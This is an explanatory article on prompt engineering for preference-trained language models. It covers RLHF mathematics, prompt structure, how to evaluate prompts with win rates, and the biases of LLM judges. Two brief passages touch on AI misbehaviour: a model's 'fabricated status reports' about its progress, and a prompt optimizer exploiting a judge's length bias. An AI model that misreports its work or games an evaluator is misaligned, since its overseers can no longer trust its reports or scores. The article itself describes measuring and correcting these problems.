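# Prompt engineering for language models trained on human preferences

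## How preference training works and what a prompt changes

Prompt engineering is choosing the text that a language model receives before it responds. That text can be a single question or pages of standing instructions, sample answers and reference documents. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for software developers, describes the aim as getting a model to consistently produce content that "meets your requirements". Consistency is the hard part because a model picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different responses.

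Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad stages. They first train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on examples of good responses and on people's choices between responses, which produces a preference-trained model. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute how likely each possible next token is. A prompt changes the output without changing the weights, because the network computes these probabilities from the preceding text.

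### Base models and the first prompts

A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation is useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and part of an encyclopedia entry on the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a preference-trained model, replied to the same words in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Even after a complete question, such as "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well produce similar questions about Germany and then Italy instead of an answer.

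Prompt engineering began as a way around this. To get an answer from a base model, users had to write the start of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. An unfinished sentence was enough for a simple fact, but for anything longer, users wrote several solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, so that the most likely continuation was a solution in the same style. These few-shot examples came into wide use around the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

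In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used trial and error to find a standard opening text that would put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode. Two of them held a competition, in which each spent an hour with the model and entered two candidates. The winning text earned GPT-3's responses the highest score from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like a response. Without careful prompting, GPT-3 usually failed to follow instructions about code, or instructions in languages other than English, even when it was able to do the task.

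### From base model to preference-trained model

The training recipe that Ouyang and colleagues set out in the same paper made much of this coaxing unnecessary. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Lambert treats the recipe as the canonical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). About 40 contractors, known as labelers, supplied most of the human judgments.

Preference training starts with fine-tuning on examples. Labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers continued GPT-3's training on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. The training task is still next-token prediction, but the data is now limited to requests followed by answers.

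The next step collects comparisons. The researchers sampled between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a labeler ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each of them one request with a preferred and a rejected response. On pairs from about 33,000 prompts the researchers then trained the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response together and puts out a single number, the reward. What gives the number its meaning is an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, which ties differences in reward to the odds of a person's choice:

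$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. If one response's reward is one point higher, people should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it is two points higher, about 88 percent. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward for a prompt would not change these probabilities.

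The reward is a rough estimate of a particular group's preferences. Labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When the researchers trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the new labelers' choices about 70 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers, and they do not claim that it captures human values in general.

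In the last step, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model generates responses to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the PPO algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers subtract from each score a penalty for drifting away from the original fine-tuned model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, averaged over responses from the new model. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new model often produces text that the old one almost never would.

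The method would break without the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a model trained for reward alone does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice the reward is imperfect, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

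Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same penalized objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

In his book, current to November 2026, Lambert describes preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He says models like ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. Most RLHF still uses a KL penalty, but Dymetman (2026) reports in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that some recent work on reasoning drops it as too conservative.

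### The parts of a prompt

Fine-tuning also teaches the model a fixed layout for conversations, called the chat template. Before a chatbot responds, its software wraps each message so far in special markers that show the writer's role, then joins the messages into one long sequence of tokens. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A preference-trained model is therefore still continuing a document, much as a base model does, but the document is laid out so that an answer comes next.

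The system prompt sits at the top and gives instructions for the whole conversation. The developer of an application usually writes it, and OpenAI's interface calls it a developer message. Lambert gives a toy example that makes a chatbot talk like a pirate, but developers more often use the system prompt to supply the date or patch unwanted behavior. OpenAI suggests starting with the assistant's purpose and style, then adding rules about what to do and what never to do. The company that made the model may place its own instructions above the developer's, and it may or may not reveal them.

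The user message is the request that a person types in a given turn. OpenAI compares the developer message to a function in a computer program and the user message to the function's arguments. The developer sets the general behavior, and the user supplies the specific case. In a long conversation, the prompt also contains the earlier turns that the software keeps, including the model's responses, so the model is continuing text that it partly wrote.

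Few-shot examples were used with base models and are still used today. The developer generally writes them, but OpenAI's guides differ on where to put them. *Prompt engineering* puts them in the developer message, while *Prompting* advises keeping task-specific details and examples in user messages.

The remaining part of the prompt is supplied documents. A user may upload them, or the developer's program may find relevant passages in a database and insert them, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Supplied documents give the model information that its training data lacked, such as a company's private records. Often neither the developer nor the user wrote them. OpenAI recommends putting them near the end of the prompt because they tend to change from one request to the next.

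### The ideal result of preference training

All of these parts, joined together, make up the $x$ on which the model's response depends. For any given $x$, RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

which is the average reward minus the penalty for drift. This problem has an exact solution:

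$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the whole prompt, and $y$ is one possible response to it.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the starting model, normally the one that fine-tuning on examples produced.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the response, given the prompt.
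- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it started.
- $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.
- $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response under the ideally trained model.

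Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus and describes this kind of training as preserving the starting model while tilting it exponentially by the reward.

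Korbak and colleagues, who write the formula for whole texts without a separate prompt, interpret it as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the revised belief. Training therefore multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. If the starting model produces one response a thousand times as often as another, then with $\beta = 1$ the rarer response needs a reward about 6.9 points higher to become equally likely.

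The prompt is in $x$, which appears in both factors of that multiplication. A different prompt changes which responses are likely under the starting model. It also changes which responses get a high reward, because the reward model scored prompt and response together. The weights stay fixed. No reward model needs to run when a chatbot answers a user, because its influence is already in the weights.

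### A worked example

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a terse one and one with an explanation, and $\beta = 1$. The numbers below are invented. In the second case, the user adds "answer in one sentence" to the question.

| Prompt | Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Terse | 0.6 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
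| Question alone | Explained | 0.4 | 2 | 2.96 | 0.64 |
| With the instruction | Terse | 0.9 | 2 | 6.65 | 0.96 |
| With the instruction | Explained | 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

For the question alone, $Z(x)$ is 1.63 + 2.96, about 4.59, and dividing each product by it gives the final probabilities. The starting model gave the terse answer the higher probability, and training reversed that because the imagined labelers liked explanations. Adding the four extra words raises the probability of the terse answer to 96 percent without changing any weights.

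The instruction affects the probability of the terse answer through both the starting probabilities and the rewards. If it had changed only the starting probabilities, leaving the rewards at 1 and 2, the terse answer would have had a probability of about 0.77. If it had changed only the rewards, the probability would have been about 0.80.

Real reward models have blind spots, so the reward can ignore the instruction. In that case, with $\beta = 1$, the user still gets a terse answer about three times in four. With $\beta = 0.25$, a much weaker penalty, the one-point lead for explanations counts four times as much in the exponent, and the probability of a terse answer falls to about 0.14. The trained model then mostly explains, even though the user asked for one sentence and the starting model would have complied nine times in ten. On this account, an instruction should work best where such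 instructions affected both people's comparisons of responses and the scores the reward model learned from them.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Real training only approximates $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways it can go wrong. The target itself can be bad because the reward doesn't capture what people want. Training can also fail to reach a good target, since there may be no setting of the network's weights that reproduces the ideal probabilities.

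Dymetman gives a toy case with five possible outputs, three of them correct, where the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. When $\beta$ is very small, the ideal model spreads its probability over the three correct outputs in the proportions 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman compares two models that fall short of this ideal. One stays close to those proportions and is correct 93 percent of the time. The other is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single output. When $\beta$ is small enough, the second model scores higher on the training objective. Dymetman argues that this is why heavy training tends to leave models with only a few of the good answers they could once give. Preference scores are more finely graded than right and wrong, so the argument does not automatically apply to chatbots. If something similar happens there, a prompt that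 asks for variety can bring out less of it than the formula suggests.

The training objective averages over the prompts in the training set and does not directly constrain the model's responses to other prompts. Those responses depend on how well the training generalizes. The InstructGPT results were encouraging. More than 96 percent of the data was in English, yet the models sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and they could answer questions about code, which was also rare in the data.

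Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot can fill in the formula's terms. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and after many rounds there is no single starting model or reward. The formula explains why a few words can matter so much and why some instructions might have little effect. But the only way to learn what a particular wording does to a particular model is to run it and compare the responses.

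## Deciding what counts as a better response and measuring it

People judge the same responses differently. The developer of a tax assistant could go by the preferences of its users, of accountants or of the company's lawyers, and a prompt that pleases one group may annoy another. So the first step, before writing any prompt, is to decide whose preferences count.

People disagree even within one group. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six volunteers had scored how well each message captured the change, from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5 percent of the messages, and on nearly half the messages their scores differed by at least two points. Averaging hides this disagreement, because a new prompt that half the users love and half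 dislike can get the same average score as the old one, just as a new prompt that nobody can tell apart from the old one would.

The developer then needs to collect many requests like those the prompt will handle in use. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o difficult science questions 100 times each, opening with either "Please" or "I order you". The choice changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set. A developer who tried both openings on only three questions could have concluded that either one was better.

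The next step is to write the criteria, ideally before anyone has seen a response. They should settle conflicts that each rater would otherwise resolve alone, such as whether a short correct answer is better than a thorough one with a small error.

The developer then needs to split the requests into a tuning set, for trying out wordings, and a held-out set that stays untouched until the end. Scores on the tuning set can overstate an improvement. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic search for a prompt to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In one set of runs, the winning prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on the examples used to choose it, but by only 0.1 points on fresh examples. Every score contains some luck, and choosing the highest of many scores tends to favor lucky ones. A person who tries twenty wordings by hand runs the same risk.

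Finally, the developer runs the old and new prompts on the same requests, with the same model version and settings, so that only the prompt differs. The old prompt should be a serious attempt, because a weak baseline makes any replacement look better than it is. Weak baselines are a recurring problem in studies of prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

### Paired comparison and the win rate

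In a paired comparison, a rater reads a request and two responses to it, then says which is better or calls a tie. The rater shouldn't know which prompt produced which response. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a small check that is a usable template. Ten volunteers compared the outputs of two prompts on 20 examples, with the prompts hidden and the left–right order randomized, and judged them on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity. Testing both prompts on the same requests also removes a good deal of noise, because some requests are hard under any prompt and that difficulty mostly cancels out when the results are compared.

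Suppose a developer collects 200 such comparisons, one for each of 200 requests. The new prompt wins 104, ties 36 and loses 60. With a tie counted as half a win, the win rate is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{104 + 36/2}{200} = 0.61.$$

To get the uncertainty, score each comparison 1, ½ or 0. The variance of these scores is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

$$s^2 = \frac{104 + 36/4}{200} - 0.61^2 \approx 0.193.$$

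The standard error is $\sqrt{0.193/200}$, or about 0.031, so a 95 percent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from about 55 to 67 percent. Since 50 percent lies outside the interval, chance alone is unlikely to explain the new prompt's lead, though the true win rate could still be only 55 percent. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many requests.

The same 200 verdicts can appear in print as several different numbers.

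| Way of reporting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties as half | (104 + 18) / 200 | 61% |
| Win rate, ties left out | 104 / 164 | 63% |
| Share of outright wins | 104 / 200 | 52% |
| Margin of wins over losses | (104 − 60) / 200 | 22 points |

The margin is a legitimate figure. If ties count as half a win, it equals $2w - 1$, where $w$ is the win rate, so it carries the same information. But it is twice the win rate's lead over 50 percent, so it misleads when a paper calls it an increase in win rate. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to rewrite users' requests, and its abstract reports "a 22% increase in the win rate" for ChatGPT. Averaged over the paper's four test sets, the rewritten requests won about 54 percent of comparisons, tied 14 percent and lost 32 percent, for a win rate of 61 percent, almost exactly as in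 the invented example above. A reader who adds 22 to an even 50 would get 72 percent, which would require a margin of 44 points. The 10 percent gain that the abstract reports for GPT-4 likewise corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent.

### Several samples per request

A model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time. Meincke and colleagues saw substantial inconsistency between identical runs even with the randomness setting at zero, and they argue that testing each question once hides it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With $R$ requests and $K$ pairs of responses for each, the standard error of the win rate is

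$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{samples}}}{RK}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{requests}}$ is the variance in how much the new prompt helps from one request to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{samples}}$ is the variance between repeated comparisons on the same request. More comparisons per request reduce only the second term.

Suppose that in the worked example two-thirds of the variance of 0.193 came from sampling. Five pairs of responses per request would then narrow the interval from 6 points either side to about 4. Getting below 3.5 would require more requests, no matter how many responses were sampled for each. The developer has to average the five scores for each request before computing the interval. Treating the results as 1,000 independent comparisons would understate the margin of error, putting it at under 3 points.

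### How often LLM judges agree with people

Five comparisons on each of 200 requests is a lot of reading, so developers often give it to an LLM judge, a language model that receives the request, both responses and the criteria, and picks a winner. They usually justify this with a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues, restated in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), that strong judges agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time on general chat. Such figures depend heavily on how ties are handled. In the same 2023 work, according to *MindTailor* (2026), people agreed with one another about 63 percent of the time when ties counted as a possible answer and 81 percent when they didn't.

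Recent figures are lower on some tasks. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, had people submit their own data-analysis problems and choose between two complete reports. On 500 pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro matched the person's choice 66 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For caregiving dialogues, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 81 percent agreement with the majority of human votes on 400 pairs.

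The 67 percent figure is hard to interpret because each pair in DSArena got only one human vote, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) measured agreement on 240 items that asked which values a response emphasized. Its judge agreed with the majority human vote 70 percent of the time, while individual people agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. The judge's higher figure doesn't show that it is better than a person, because individual quirks tend to cancel out in a majority vote, which makes it easier to match than one person's answer.

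He and colleagues correct for this. They remove each human rater in turn, score that person against the median of the remaining raters, and use the result as the standard for the judge. On three software tasks, the best judges from the original studies all fell below this human standard overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges. Some judges seemed to beat the humans on the items that people disputed most, but a human evaluated the same way could show the same apparent advantage, because selecting items on which certain raters disagreed makes those raters score worse.

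If a judge's errors are random, they shrink the measured difference between two prompts without favoring either one. For example, if the judge agrees with people 67 percent of the time, a true win rate of 61 percent (leaving ties aside) is measured as $0.67 \times 0.61 + 0.33 \times 0.39$, or about 54 percent. Testing on more requests can make up for the lost precision. Systematic errors are worse because more verdicts don't correct them and make the wrong result look more certain.

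### Order of presentation

Some judges favor whichever response they read first, or whichever they read second. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from four older open-weight families judge every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55 percent of cases overall and in 79 percent for Google's Gemma 2. Indecision alone can't explain these rates, because a judge that picks a given response with probability $p$ regardless of order will give two different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds one half.

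The direction of position bias isn't a fixed trait of the model either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model changed its verdict on 329 pairs of summaries when their order changed, and on 273 of those pairs it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same on 794 of the 908 pairs where its verdict changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a position bias close to zero for Kimi K2.5 and, on average, for three Anthropic judges.

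Developers can correct for position bias by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the verdicts, so that contradictory verdicts count as a tie. This cancels the effect of a judge choosing by position alone, but requires twice as many judgments. As Awuni and colleagues point out, it also discards any real preference the judge had on the reversed pairs. If half the pairs reverse and the new prompt wins 70 percent of the rest, the reported win rate is 60 percent. Developers should therefore report the reversal rate next to the win rate. Randomizing the order once per pair requires half as many judgments and also balances the bias on average, but it leaves the position effect in the data as noise.

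### Length and formatting

Response length matters more than response order when comparing two prompts, because a new prompt often changes the length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested the effect of length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, beat its own ordinary responses 22.9 percent of the time when told to be concise and 64.3 percent of the time when asked for as much detail as possible. A prompt optimizer, a program that searches for better prompts automatically, can exploit a fault like this without anyone intending it.

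Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things:

$$P(\text{new preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \text{length}}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The term $\theta$ stands for the overall advantage of the system under test, $\phi$ for the effect of length, and $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of instruction $x$, which $\psi$ weights. The length difference is divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh function flattens it, so that going from long to very long adds little. After fitting the regression, the method sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted probabilities. This length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the system if both responses had been equally long. It ran from 41.9 percent for the concise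 instruction to 51.6 percent for the detailed one, so most of the effect disappeared. Across models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The same regression can include formatting, such as the presence of lists.

The regression needs both long and short responses from each side of the comparison. If a new prompt makes nearly every response longer, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the prompt's other effects. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) tentatively attributes some of its own results to this problem, where one model's responses had grown by 1,883 characters on average. It suggests deliberately prompting for some shorter or longer responses to supply the missing lengths.

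It is less clear how biased current judges still are toward longer responses. *Reliability without Validity* audited 21 judges on one set of chat questions and found almost no length bias, though it warns against assuming the same for other tasks. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favored longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. All five usually chose the longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. A longer response can be better because it is more complete, which is a reason to report the raw win rate as well. Human raters also chose the longer response in about 70 percent of usable comparisons in the votes that one judge benchmark drew on.

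### Favoring their own family

Judges also tend to favor responses from models related to them. Strong models win more often with every judge, so Awuni and colleagues compared how judges from four model families rated the same responses. In all four families, responses got more support from their own family's judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may partly explain this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge per token, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent.

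Newer models show the tendency as well. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient toward models from their own families. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found no family bias in Llama and Mistral models. In medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the judges' bias toward their own answers.

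The standard remedy for a judge that favors its own model family is to use one from an unrelated family. This bias should matter less when comparing two prompts on one model, because both responses come from the same family and it should largely cancel. Some may remain if one prompt steers the model toward phrasing similar to the judge's own, perhaps because a model from the judge's family wrote that prompt. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight untrained judges did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

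### The wording of the judge's own instructions

An LLM judge also runs on a prompt, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often rewording that prompt changes the verdict. The study gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Because judges can contradict themselves even when the prompt stays the same, the study also repeated each instruction word for word and subtracted the resulting disagreement to isolate the effect of rewording.

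Rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 4.5 points when judges chose the better of two responses, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Collapsing those ratings to high or low reduced the loss to 7.4 points, so much of the instability came from having five grades. This is a good argument for asking judges to choose between responses instead of scoring them. The 4.5-point figure is uncertain, though, because many of the 25 judges are related models from the same companies. After allowing for that, the researchers could not establish that the loss exceeded two points, which they had set as the smallest loss that matters in practice. The test included no OpenAI models.

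The researchers withdrew the first version of the benchmark, in which the correct response always came first, so always answering "A" earned a perfect score. One instruction also reversed the meaning of yes and no.

This is a reason for developers to settle the judge's wording before the comparison starts and to repeat the final comparison under a second wording. If 4.5 percent of verdicts flipped, all against the leading prompt, a win rate of 61 percent would stay above 50 percent, but a win rate of 53 percent would not. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts changed even between identical runs, most often on nearly tied pairs, and that the least stable judge was about 40 times less stable than the most stable. Two versions of one prompt are likely to produce many nearly tied pairs.

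### Calibrating a judge against human ratings

If the wording of a judge's prompt affects its verdicts, a developer can tune the wording until the verdicts match people's. This requires a set of human ratings and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The common choice is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each say "yes" half the time, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If 90 percent of the human ratings are "yes", a judge that always says "yes" agrees with them 90 percent of the time but has a kappa of zero.

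*AutoRefine* (2026) describes a typical procedure for judges of computer code. The current judge prompt is run on a training set, a language model reads each disagreement and proposes edits, and results on a separate validation set determine which version to keep. Every new reason to fail a piece of code must be paired with a reason to pass one, or the judge drifts toward rejecting everything. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), about 50 revisions raised kappa from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so the researchers ignored small gains. They also rejected edits that produced the right verdict for the wrong reason.

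Acharya and colleagues applied their automatic search to the same job, using HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people rated responses from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across six judge models, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones averaged 0.555 with a handwritten rubric and 0.674 after the search. Drafting up to 15 new rubrics at once and keeping the best did worse on average than the handwritten one. In the improved rubric, complexity and verbosity were descriptions that shouldn't lower the overall score, and the judge had to name a specific, central error before marking an answer down to 3. However, the 0.674 comes from the same 400 responses that the search used to choose among rubrics, so much of the gain could disappear on new examples, as it did in the film-review runs.

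Even after calibration, a fixed judge can lose agreement with people because the conversations it rates have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift in *PromptOps*. In their tests on customer-service chats, retuning the judge's prompt could restore its performance, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. A developer who relies on a judge for long needs a steady supply of new human ratings.

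### Being preferred and being correct

All of this measures preference, and people don't always prefer the correct response. Sun and colleagues asked voters for their reasons. In comparisons where voters gave a reason, they cited "more complete" 61 percent of the time and "more accurate" 48 percent of the time. Reports with more figures and tables won more often, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them.

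They then looked at 37 pairs in which one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report 40.5 percent of the time, and the three LLM judges chose it 68 to 78 percent of the time. The sample is small, and the comparison favors the judges because their own consensus determined which report counted as more correct. Still, in some cases the more correct report was clear. In one survival analysis, a person preferred the report with the stronger charts, while two of the judges explained that the other report had handled incomplete observations properly and hadn't mistaken a lack of significant difference for proof of equality. A user who wants to see the main findings quickly may never check such things.

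Correctness therefore needs its own score, from an answer key, a test that runs the code, or an expert with time to check. It also needs a standard for how often the model must be right, and that choice can greatly change the result. When Meincke and colleagues counted a question as solved only if GPT-4o got it right in all 100 attempts, most of their prompts barely beat random guessing. The same model looked far more capable when they required only 51 correct attempts.

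## Writing the instructions

With test requests and criteria ready, the developer can write a first prompt. The companies that train the models publish detailed advice on wording, but most of it comes without measurements. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* sets "less effective" wordings beside "more effective" ones but gives no figures. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that telling the model to check every progress claim against actual results "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports in the company's tests, but doesn't give the rates. The guides are a good source of wordings to try. Outside researchers have tested some of the advice, mostly on older or smaller models.

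### A first prompt by hand

The instructions should start with what the user should have at the end and how to tell whether the response succeeded. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* gives a customer support example in which the model must resolve the customer's issue end to end. To succeed, the model must base its decision on the available policy and account data, complete any permitted action before responding, and ask for the smallest missing detail if it lacks evidence. OpenAI prefers this approach to a fixed list of steps unless the exact order matters, because such a list can rule out better routes and make answers mechanical. Developers can often reuse the criteria they wrote for raters in this part of the prompt with little change.

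The prompt also needs to include the facts the model lacks. Anthropic compares the model to a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the company's norms. Even a capable model can't work out a private refund policy, and it may guess if it has no instructions for handling missing information. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) suggests telling the model to say when the data are insufficient. Facts the model already has only take up space. For instance, OpenAI tells developers to leave the current date out of GPT-5.5 prompts unless they need a particular time zone or a business date.

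In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of them. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met requirements 22.6 percent less often, on average, when the prompt didn't state them. Still, in 41.1 percent of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9 percent for conditional ones, such as warning travelers about bad weather. A first prompt should therefore devote more words to special cases than to the general qualities of a good answer.

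Stating everything has a drawback too, because models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt contains many. In the same study, models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0 percent and Llama's to 79.7 percent. This may be less of a problem with newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions, though also more sensitive to unclear ones.

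An unusual rule should come with its reason. Instead of a bare "NEVER use ellipses", Anthropic's guide suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. A model told about the speech engine can also avoid tables and emoticons, which the rule doesn't mention. The explanation also lets whoever maintains the prompt know to delete the rule if the product stops using speech. For a whole request, Anthropic suggests naming the larger task, the people it is for and what the result will let them do. None of the guides reports how much a reason improves compliance.

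Developers should also tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid. Anthropic proposes asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" rather than writing "Do not use markdown". A prohibition removes one option and leaves the model to choose among all the others. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* gives an example from web design. That model defaults to cream backgrounds, and telling it not to use cream tends to produce another stock palette, while listing specific colors works reliably.

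Prohibitions also fail outright. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 2,500 prompts that each called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade the expected word. Let $P_0$ be the probability that the model gives that word when nothing forbids it. The chance that the model used the word despite the prohibition roughly followed

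$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}},$$

which gives about 5 percent for a word the model would almost never have used and 45 percent for one it would almost always have used. Naming the word sometimes made matters worse. On about 1,000 of the prompts, $P_0$ was below 0.2. On 62 of these the forbidden word was the model's top answer under the prohibition, which had raised the word's probability by 41 points on average.

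This supports the advice less than it seems to. In the experiment, the forbidden word was often the only good answer, which is rarely the case with style rules. The experiment also compared the prohibition with no instruction, rather than with a positive one. OpenAI doesn't follow the advice consistently. *Using GPT-6* includes a sample prompt that bans "delve", "genuinely" and a list of other stock phrases.

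Tone is harder to specify. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that "friendly" and "empathetic" can be ambiguous and recommends describing the writing choices behind them. Its sample prompt asks the model to state the answer directly, acknowledge a reported problem before giving the next step, reassure only when relevant, and omit generic praise. A rater can check each of these, but two raters may disagree about what counts as friendly. The GPT-5.5 guide separates this kind of instruction from "collaboration style", which covers when the assistant should ask a question, make an assumption or check its work.

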